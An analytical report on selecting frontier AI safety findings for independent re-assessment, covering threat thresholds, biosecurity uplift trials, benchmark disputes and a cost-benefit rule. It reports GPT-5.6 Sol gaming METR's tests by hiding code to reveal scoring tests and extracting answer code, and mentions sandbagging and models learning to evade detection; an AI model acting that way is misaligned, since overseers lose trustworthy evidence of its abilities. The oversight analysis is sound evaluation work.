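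The next premise is that the harm from errors ranges enormously, from annoyed customers to mass casualties. Another is that second assessments catch some errors in time for somebody to act, as SecureBio did before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. If all the premises are true and evaluators can't examine everything, they should begin where an undetected error would do the most harm.

Threat potential alone doesn't quite settle which systems need a second assessment, because the chance of an error matters too. Suppose one model has a 2% chance that its first assessment misses a problem that would cause 1,000 units of harm, and another has a 10% chance of a miss that would cause 50. The expected harm is 20 units for the first model and 5 for the second, so the more harmful miss deserves attention first even though it is less likely. If its probability fell to 0.2%, its expected harm would be 2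 units and the order would reverse. Threat potential is a good guide on its own only when the harms from errors differ by a larger factor than their probabilities do.

For frontier systems this is often plausible, since the worst outcomes are so much worse than ordinary ones. It's less clear whether errors are more common where the stakes are high. Developers probably test more carefully for weapons skills than for minor faults. But the Frontier Model Forum observes that benchmark scores become less reliable as a model approaches a threshold of concern, because a small improvement could be real progress towards a dangerous ability.

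The Forum also suggests that developers include too many models in their in-depth testing rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests. That's sensible advice for a company whose automated comparisons take days. Outside evaluators can't follow it as freely, because testing a harmless model leaves them less time to test a dangerous one. According to *Frontier AI auditing*, they already choose what to assess partly by expected risk and partly by how much they would learn from the work.

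### When the developer estimates the stakes

The developer usually knows most about the system, so it will often estimate the threat potential itself. A developer that has missed a dangerous ability will tend to report a low threat potential. If evaluators choose systems by that report, they will skip the ones the developer misjudged most badly.

An assessor can judge threat potential by asking, for example, how bad it would be if a model could design a new pathogen, given who can use it and what safeguards it has. This doesn't require deciding whether the model can design one, so the assessor doesn't need the developer's test results. The answer still depends on the developer's description of the safeguards, which can be wrong, as Anthropic's contractor exchanges showed.

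The other part is to select systems by signs that the developer doesn't control. Anyone can see whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are available for download. Revenue appears in a company's accounts. An outside evaluator can also run its own tests. SecureBio, for example, keeps some of its tasks private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training, which would make its score weaker evidence of its ability.

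The signs that developers don't control tend to be the least informative about danger. A company's revenue, for example, doesn't indicate whether its model has dangerous virology skills. The developer's capability thresholds are much more directly related to danger, but the developer usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

Outside signs could be combined with the developer's findings by having the signs set a minimum level of scrutiny, which the findings could raise but never lower. Evaluators would look harder if the developer reported a dangerous ability, but would still examine the model to the minimum level if it reported none. Anthropic accepts the general point in its policy, which says that third parties would ideally determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate.

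### Comparing the available signs

Legislators mostly set thresholds by computing power and revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Frontier AI auditing* instead proposes including systems that are at most 12 months behind the best performance on a broad set of general benchmarks.

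| Sign | Figure | Dangerous systems it may leave out | Systems it may include needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations (EU), 10²⁶ (California) | Efficient, specialised or heavily scaffolded models | Large models with weak dangerous skills |
| Company revenue | $500 million a year (California, together with compute) | Models from start-ups and research laboratories | Modest models from rich companies |
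| Benchmark level | At most 12 months behind the best (*Frontier AI auditing*) | Models that are dangerous in one field and poor in others | Capable models with no special hazard |
| Size of the jump | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements (Anthropic, 2024 policy) | Models that improve in many small steps | Models that improve only in harmless skills |
| Capability threshold | Usually a description rather than a number | Models whose abilities the tests failed to draw out | Models that score well on a poor test |

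A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but a fixed limit becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic gives the example of training efficiency tripling each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A model with that ability would fall below California's limit within the first year and below the EU's during the third, although it would be just as dangerous. A limit on training compute also leaves out the compute used to run the model, which *Frontier AI auditing* notes has become more important to performance. The European Commission can partly compensate for these gaps by designating models below the EU's limit.

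A company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do, because a start-up can train a powerful model before it has many customers. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an assessment, but only a rough guide to how many people use its products, since a company that gives its model away may earn little from a system that millions of people use.

The benchmark limit measures performance directly, but the number of models above it depends on the speed of progress. Many models fall between the best model of a year ago and today's best when progress is fast, but few do when it slows, although the remaining models could be just as dangerous as before. Developers may also report scores under conditions that suit them, so it helps if outsiders can run the benchmarks.

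A large jump over the previous model is a good reason for concern because it may bring unplanned abilities. The Frontier Model Forum adds that new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer, can change the risk even if benchmark scores are lower. It also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

Capability thresholds are the most relevant sign that a system needs a second assessment, but they are often loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.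 The scores cover only written policies, so a company may do better in practice, but an outsider can't tell from a loose threshold when the company should ask for a second assessment.

How a rule combines the signs also matters. California imposes its heavier duties only when compute and revenue are both high, which spares small companies but misses a dangerous model if either figure is low. *Frontier AI auditing* suggests separate thresholds for general capability and for particular dangers, and meeting any one would be enough. This would miss fewer dangerous systems but include more harmless ones, so the proposal also mentions regulators with enough technical knowledge to grant quick exemptions. For choosing second assessments by threat potential, using several separate thresholds seems better, as long as somebody can quickly exempt the systems that are obviously harmless. The thresholds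 will still go out of date, and a policy proposal from Anthropic would have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year.

### Four hard cases

Most of these rules would miss a small specialised biology model. For example, a university might train a model on genetic sequences and find that it can propose changes to a virus. Such a model uses little compute, earns no revenue, does badly on general benchmarks and may not count as a general-purpose model. A US executive order of October 2023 addressed this by setting a reporting limit of 10²³ operations for models that mainly used biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general limit, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum also makes an exception to its compute floor for such models.

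An evaluator who selects models by threat potential would ask what kind of data each model learned from and what it can design. The answers won't always justify a full assessment, because turning a biological sequence into a weapon still requires laboratory skills that the model doesn't provide. But the Forum points out that people can combine models with complementary strengths. A general chatbot could explain the laboratory work while a biology model supplied the design, so an assessor who tested each alone might underestimate the threat from both.

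The main difficulty with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, is that users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't correct a mistake after release. Methods of drawing out abilities also improve, so users may find abilities months later that nobody could reach at launch. A second assessment is therefore much more useful before release than after it, and it should cover retrained versions of the model, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The need is greatest where outside testing is least regular. In January 2026, *Frontier AI auditing* described open-weight developers' engagement with outside assessors as variable and reported no known outside tests of Chinese models before their release.

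A developer may argue that stronger models are already available for download, so one more adds little danger. If so, the new model's threat potential is lower, because withholding it would prevent little harm. However, this comparison holds only if the older models are safe enough or their danger cannot be undone. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if each company measures its risk against its competitors'.

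A model that a company uses only internally has few users, no revenue of its own and no public benchmark scores. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed such a model, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Keeping a model inside the company mostly protects against misuse by the public. It protects less against a model that acts on its own, especially one that helps train its successors or produces the evidence about their safety. Someone might also steal the weights.

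Outsiders can select an internal model for a second assessment only if they know about it, so a useful sign is whether the developer has a duty to report on it. Under its own policy, Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The rule covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, but not biological weapons. Excluding biological weapons makes sense if only trusted staff can use the model, but much less sense if a foreign intelligence service could steal it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use.

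The last hard case is a minor update. Developers often justify lighter testing by comparing a model with one they have already assessed. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the capabilities of the company's strongest model. Such comparisons save a lot of work, but small improvements compound, so six updates that each improve performance by 5% improve it by about 34% in total. It is safer to compare a new model with the last version that outsiders examined than with the previous release, from which it may differ very little.

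A hazard can also change without a new model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. This change did not make the capability assessment less valid, but the hazard needed to be reassessed. *Frontier AI auditing* mentions an early tool, stampr-AI, that detects changes in a model by checking its responses for a "fingerprint". Evaluators could use a tool like this to notice unannounced updates, then check whether their earlier findings still apply.

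### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 findings

Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons show how the criterion works. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed for novel ones. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to complete work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists worldwide.

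When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. In 2026 it treated several models, including Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

A second assessment of the CB-1 finding would do little to catch a missed capability, because Anthropic already assumes that the models have it. An outside assessor could only discover that they don't. Testing whether the filters work would be more useful, since the public's safety now depends on them.

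The CB-2 finding has a much higher threat potential. If it is wrong, the consequences could be as bad as a pandemic. Anthropic designed its CB-1 protections mainly to stop individuals and small teams, but for CB-2 it recommends that the industry adopt security that also holds against well-resourced groups. A miss could therefore leave the model with protections meant for weaker opponents. Anthropic reduces the danger by running the models on its own servers, limiting access to Mythos and filtering a wide range of biology requests on Fable. But it also bases its conclusions about some models partly on comparisons with others, as it did with Opus 5 and Fable 5, so an error about one of the strongest models could carry over to the rest.

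Anthropic can also change the threshold. It revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, and according to Constantin, the wording changed from models that "significantly help" to models that "functionally substitute" for experts. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Under the old wording, the same evidence might have supported a different judgment. The new wording may still be better, since helping a team of experts is less dangerous than replacing an expert the team lacks. But anyone who used Anthropic's threshold to choose systems for a second assessment would have had to notice the change.

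The evidence is also open to doubt. For Mythos 5.1, the CB-2 conclusion relied heavily on the opinions of a small number of human experts, and only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. In an automated test of RNA design, the model was limited to one million tokens (short pieces of text) and might have done better with more. An outsider could check both points by recruiting more experts and raising the token limit, though neither point shows that the conclusion is wrong.

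Anthropic has disclosed no outside test of this conclusion for Mythos 5.1, although METR tested the model for other risks. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reaching CB-2 would not by itself make review mandatory. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its safety commitments, can request a review of any report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August one.

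Outsiders have examined Anthropic's reasoning more closely elsewhere. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this part of the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In a response to a recent Anthropic risk report, SecureBio explained how an outsider with all the unpublished data and answers to follow-up questions could reach a public verdict on chemical and biological risks. That would be a review rather than a fresh assessment, but it would require no new laboratory work and could begin with Anthropic's existing results.

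## Unresolved disagreement and untested agreement

Threat potential measures how much harm an error would do, but not whether anyone has made one. Disagreement is sometimes evidence that someone has. If one competent assessor concludes that a model can plan a cyberattack unaided and another concludes that it can't, at least one of them is wrong. That is a good reason to assess the model again, and it was one of Wilson's conditions for appointing a devil's advocate. But many apparent disagreements about AI systems aren't contradictions of this kind, and a new assessment wouldn't resolve them.

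### What counts as a disagreement

An unresolved disagreement is a difference between competent assessors, or between sound measurements, that remains after people have discussed the evidence. A complaint from someone who misread the results doesn't count.

Uncertainty that everyone shares doesn't qualify either. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and some expert opinions, and mentioned no team that had reached a firm conclusion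 either way. An outsider with the same results could have agreed that nobody knew yet.

OpenAI needed more evidence and could gather much of it itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, the model also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical by 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). Outside tests were still worthwhile because the stakes were high, and OpenAI had promised some. But if evaluators treated every "cannot rule out" as a dispute, they would penalise candour, because a developer that admitted its doubts would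 face a review it could have avoided by writing "below Critical" on the same evidence.

Another test wouldn't settle a dispute about how much risk is acceptable. When OpenAI tried to talk Astra out of its cybersecurity rules, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company judged that its safeguards as a whole, which also include filters and monitoring, reduced the risk enough for a release. Someone could accept these figures and still think that a model this capable should refuse more than 91.5% of such requests. The company's leaders or a regulator must decide how much risk to accept.

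Disputes often mix facts and values. To separate them, a reviewer can ask each side which test result would change its conclusion. If neither side can name one, they probably disagree about something an evaluator can't measure.

Better reporting alone can remove some differences. When Astra came out, news reports compared its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW reported that the two models had played under different conditions and acknowledged that it had printed the comparison without saying so. Labeling each score with its test conditions would have prevented the confusion.

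### Three scores from the same runs

Scoring rules can cause disagreement even when everyone looks at the same test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. It gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and then estimated the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as how long people would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

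METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use for scoring. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

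| Cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Finding a loophole is a different skill from solving the task |

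METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Rerunning the same tasks under the same conditions would probably lead to the same disagreement. A second team could read the records to check whether METR had identified the cheating correctly, but it would still have to choose a rule for scoring it.

Whether a result obtained by cheating should count depends on the hazard. If the worry is that a model could automate AI research, a forged result shouldn't count, because it doesn't advance the research. But finding an unintended way in is the skill that matters for breaking into a computer network. To settle how capable GPT-5.6 Sol is at honest software work, a second assessment would need to close the loopholes, clarify the instructions and add longer tasks. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a new version of the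 test might produce fewer doubtful cases.

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, yet METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. A disagreement matters most when the competing answers fall on different sides of a capability threshold, which a large numerical gap doesn't guarantee. But because its own measurement had become unreliable, METR had to depend more on the developer's evidence. It based its conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

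### One model under two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 has produced an unusually well-documented dispute about how to set up a test, although it does not test for dangerous abilities. The model being tested plays simple games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI objected to the official set-up in July 2026. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff, explains that the testing software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the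 deletions with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness (the software that connects the model to the games) lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use maximum effort, at 62.7% and 98.6%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

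Both results are sound. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal tools, so it is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize decided to report both, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the two conditions. The factual dispute is mostly over, although people may still disagree about which number to emphasize. OpenAI used 99.9% in its launch announcement and described the benchmark as saturated.

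For a hazard assessment, the set-up closest to what a dangerous user could obtain is usually more relevant. If customers get the memory features, a test without them may miss an ability those customers would have. A second assessment can settle this kind of disagreement by giving the model the same tasks under each set-up and changing one feature at a time. OpenAI's comparison changed two settings together, so its main figures don't show how much each contributed.

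Assessors can always test a system in another set-up. For example, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs, and the model built small libraries of tools for particular games. So an assessor who wants a final answer must first decide which users and tools the finding should cover.

OpenAI had an obvious reason to investigate a low score on a prestigious benchmark. A developer has much less reason to find out why its model did badly at designing a weapon, since a higher score could mean more safeguards and a later release. Developers' objections are therefore unlikely to correct every test that underestimates dangerous abilities.

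### Question tests and a laboratory trial

Two sound tests can also disagree because they measure different parts of one hazard, such as the risk that AI models help beginners make dangerous viruses. Many biology tests consist of questions for the model to answer. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, covers practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). According to a post published by METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

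Even question tests can give conflicting results. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the OpenAI models it compared, including o3, beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions. But all of them scored below the 42% of the median scientist with a PhD on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what beginners could do in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

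Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Participants got goals but no procedures, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The trial is weaker evidence against the question tests than these percentages suggest. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting success rates of about 40% and 19% respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that models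 made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) helps show where the disagreement lies. Its 57 participants were also beginners and its AI models were also from 2025, but the participants worked on computer-based tasks, some for up to 13 hours. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with models scored 27.7%, beginners without them scored 5.1%, and experts without them scored 22.2%. Across all tasks, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. The paper describes the group with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

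Beginners could therefore get a lot of useful knowledge out of the models. All of this research used models from roughly the same period, so better models can't explain why the laboratory trial's results differed. Much of the difference probably comes from the step between a correct answer and successful laboratory work. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. But part of the difference arose earlier, when beginners questioned the models. In the computer-based study, the models often did better alone than with a beginner using them. In the trial, 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded an image, and the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials.

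Settling this would take a new laboratory trial rather than another question test. The trial would need current models, participants who had more practice with them, and either more people or tasks that more people could finish. Measuring progress at every step would also help researchers learn from participants who didn't finish. One of the earlier trial's researchers writes in the post on METR's site that the work occupied four people for over a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The researcher proposes running such trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, to check the quicker tests that developers use at each release. The proposal assumes that a developer can still strengthen its safeguards after a release, so it doesn't work for models that people can download.

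Even a perfect trial with beginners couldn't show whether a model can replace the rare experts that Anthropic had in mind for its CB-2 threshold. The researcher expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define.

### Different conclusions from similar evidence

People can also disagree without having conflicting test results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the trial's results came out. One question was about the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor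 of 200.

A new test of a model won't necessarily help here, because the forecasters may disagree about laboratory skill, the number of people with harmful intentions or something else. A second assessor would do better to go through the reasoning with both sides until they find the first claim they disagree on, and then test that claim if possible. The trial tested one such claim. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The answers also moved closer together.

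The trial's results seem to have partly resolved this disagreement, but the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and some may have just moved towards the group. The narrower range shows that they agreed more but doesn't establish that they were right.

### When everyone agrees

Selecting only disputed judgments could leave out some that most need attention, because people who agree may have stopped looking for reasons to think otherwise. Intelligence officials saw this danger when they argued about devil's advocates in 1974 and 1975. Graham wanted an artificial dissent for estimates that passed unanimously every year, and even Carver, who opposed a formal procedure, thought that nearly unanimous papers needed special care.

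The forecasts for the laboratory trial support this concern. Superforecasters and virologists disagreed about how well beginners would do, but the median member of each group expected AI models to help. Across all the forecasters, the median prediction was that 27% of the people with models, or about 21 people, would complete the core sequence, but only four did. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate predictions, although the groups were too small to show that expertise makes forecasts worse.

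Agreement about an AI system often means only that nobody else has run a test. Anthropic has disclosed no outside test of its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, for example, which may be why there is no conflicting result. Agreement is much better evidence when another assessor used a method that could have led to a different answer, provided the two assessments don't share an error.

METR describes another case in which good results could be misleading. It found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. METR said it might be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Outside tests can't settle whether it has, because evaluators would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems. A series of clean results might therefore call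 for a different kind of assessment, even if nobody disputes them.

But we should also expect assessors to agree when the answer is obvious. Every competent assessor would agree that a small translation model can't run a cyberattack, and testing it again would waste scarce time.

An invented example shows what each side gets right. Suppose developers publish 200 safety findings in a year, and assessors dispute 20 of them. If 30% of the disputed findings and 5% of the other 180 are wrong, there are 6 errors among the disputed findings and 9 among the rest. A disputed finding is six times as likely to be wrong as an undisputed one, so it makes sense for an evaluator to start with the disputed findings. But an evaluator who checks only those will miss 9 of the 15 errors.

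### How people could exploit the rules

If disagreement leads to a second assessment, people can create disagreement on purpose. A competitor could delay a rival's release by paying someone to dispute the rival's safety findings, and an evaluator could raise doubts to get more work. A developer could also keep disputing an unfavourable outside result so that the matter stayed open while customers were already using the model.

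One defence is to require objections that others can check. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 is a good model because the company identified two settings, explained how they affected the score and measured the difference. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but others could judge the objection without trusting its motives. The rules could likewise require anyone who disputes a safety finding to name the claim, give evidence against it and say what result would settle the matter. A deadline would limit the delay, and a review wouldn't automatically have to stop a release, though it may be better to wait when the possible harm is very large.

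These requirements shouldn't be too strict, because a dissenter may lack the access needed to prove an objection. A researcher who suspects a test missed something may be unable to run a better one. Dissenters in this position should only have to describe a plausible fault and a test that would reveal it.

The opposite abuse is hiding disagreement. If a published dissent leads to a costly review, a developer has a reason to choose agreeable evaluators, leave a minority view out of a report or avoid commissioning another test. Contracts can make disagreement easier to hide. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and said it had not changed its conclusions because of it. Still, METR warned readers against treating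 its evaluation as robust formal oversight. When an evaluator working under such a contract reports no disagreement, readers can't tell whether it agreed.

A developer could also get around a rule that singled out unanimous findings by including a mild objection to a minor point and claiming that its staff had already debated the matter.

### Protecting dissent and sampling agreement

A protected channel would let employees and outside evaluators report a disagreement directly to the people who choose which systems get a second assessment. The developer wouldn't be able to block or edit the message, and would be forbidden to fire the sender or end their contract in retaliation. The evidence may include unreleased models or details of a weapon, so the channel would have to handle confidential information, and the recipients would need permission to see it.

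Channels like this work only if someone disagrees and is willing to say so. In a small team, the company might guess who wrote an anonymous message. And if all the assessors have overlooked the same thing, none of them will report it.

Random selection doesn't depend on anyone's courage or suspicion. In the example with 200 findings, evaluators could examine all 20 disputed ones and a random tenth of the rest, which is 18. Those 18 would contain about one error on average, with roughly a 60% chance of including at least one. That's few errors for almost as much work as the disputed cases require. Over several years, however, the sample would also provide an estimate of how often agreed findings are wrong, which evaluators could use to decide whether they were spending too much or too little time on disputes.

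A 10% sample also does little to discourage concealment. A developer that hid a disagreement would cut its chance of a review from 100% to 10%, and might think that worth doing. Evaluators could instead make the chance of a review depend on threat potential. Suppose that 20 of the 180 agreed findings concern systems that could do exceptional harm. Evaluators could examine 10 of those and 8 of the other 160. They would still do 18 assessments, but a developer with a very dangerous model would face a 50% chance of a review even if no one had reported a disagreement. For the few systems with the highest threat potential, it may be better to examine every one.

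Developers would have to trust that the draw was fair, and the public would have to trust that nobody had arranged for a favoured company to escape it. Hong and colleagues had a similar problem assigning people to the two groups in their trial. An independent statistician used public random numbers from the US standards agency NIST, and the team registered in advance the exact times whose numbers it would use. Whoever selects AI systems for review could do the same, as long as developers had to submit their findings before the draw.

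## Weighing the benefit of a second assessment against its cost

A single decision rule can combine threat potential and unresolved disagreement. Threat potential determines how much harm a second assessment could prevent, and disagreement is evidence about how likely it is to prevent any. The rule also has to account for the assessment's drawbacks, including the harm a false alarm would do.

Suppose that a first assessment has found no danger. A second assessment is then worth doing when

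r × d × L > C + (1 − r) × f × K

On the left, r is the chance that the system is dangerous despite the clean result, d is the chance that the second assessment catches the danger, and L is the loss avoided if it does. L equals the threat potential if somebody acts on the finding in time. On the right, C is the cost of the assessment, including any delay to the release. The remaining term is the expected cost of a false alarm. It is the product of the chance that the system is safe (1 − r), the chance f that the second assessor calls a safe system dangerous, and the cost K of that mistake, such as filters that block harmless research.

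### A worked example

Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems (20%) are dangerous. The first assessor misses 20% of the dangerous systems and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. Then 760 systems get a clean result, 40 of them dangerous and 720 safe, so r is 40/760, or about 5.3%.

A second assessor, who is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, tests all 760 systems. This assessor catches 32 of the 40 dangerous systems and raises false alarms on 72 of the safe ones. If each assessment costs 1 unit and each false alarm costs 10, the total is 760 + 720 = 1,480 units, or about 46 for each dangerous system caught. The second assessments are therefore worthwhile when L is more than about 46.

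The result depends heavily on these invented numbers. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | L must exceed about |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Assessors dispute the first finding, and r is 30% | 7 |
| Only 2% of systems are dangerous to begin with | 553 |
| The second assessor catches 40% of the missed dangers instead of 80% | 93 |
| Each assessment costs 5 units instead of 1 | 141 |
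| A false alarm costs 100 units instead of 10 | 249 |
| Two assessments have already come back clean | 204 |

The 30% is the error rate for disputed findings in the earlier example with 200 findings. At that rate, a second assessment is worthwhile even for a system with fairly low threat potential. The value of d falls if the second assessor shares the first's data or methods, because both assessors may miss the same things.

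False alarms are a bigger part of the cost than they may seem. In the example, 72 of the second assessor's 104 alarms are false. If the developer cancelled a release after every alarm, K would be very high. If it only ran more tests, K would be much lower, and second assessments would be worthwhile for many more systems.

### High threat "or" disagreement, high threat "and" disagreement

In the example with 200 findings, assessors disputed 20, and another 20 were undisputed findings about systems that could do exceptional harm. Suppose 5 of the disputed findings were also about such systems. If either high threat or disagreement were enough to trigger a second assessment, 40 findings would be selected, and about seven of them would be wrong, assuming error rates of 30% for disputed findings and 5% for undisputed ones. If both were required, only 5 findings would be selected, and one or two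 of them would be wrong.

The "and" rule finds more errors per assessment, but it skips all 20 undisputed findings about very dangerous systems. Those 20 findings contain one error on average, and that error could do more harm than all the errors in findings about ordinary systems combined.

Under Wilson's proposal, meeting any one of his conditions was enough to justify appointing a devil's advocate. Several people interviewed for the CIA's 1977 monograph preferred to require all of them. Under that stricter rule, nobody would have been appointed to challenge the judgment of October 1973, because it was undisputed.

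People on both sides worried about costs. According to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, Wilson told Colby that several people feared the non-monetary costs might outweigh the benefits. The monograph was meant to encourage alternative analysis within the limits of available time and resources. Whether a system should have to meet one criterion or all of them to get a second assessment depends partly on how much time and resources the assessment takes. Requiring only one is reasonable for an afternoon's review, because a wasted afternoon is a small loss. For a month of fresh testing, it is easier to defend requiring all of them, with an exception for the most dangerous systems.

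### Matching effort to the case

This suggests using several levels of effort. Suppose that a full assessment costs 1 unit, catches 80% of the missed dangers, and raises false alarms on 10% of safe systems, while a lighter check costs 0.2 units, catches 30%, and raises false alarms on 2%. The grid shows the best choice for each kind of system, along with the net benefit of each option. These numbers are only illustrative, and others would change the choices.

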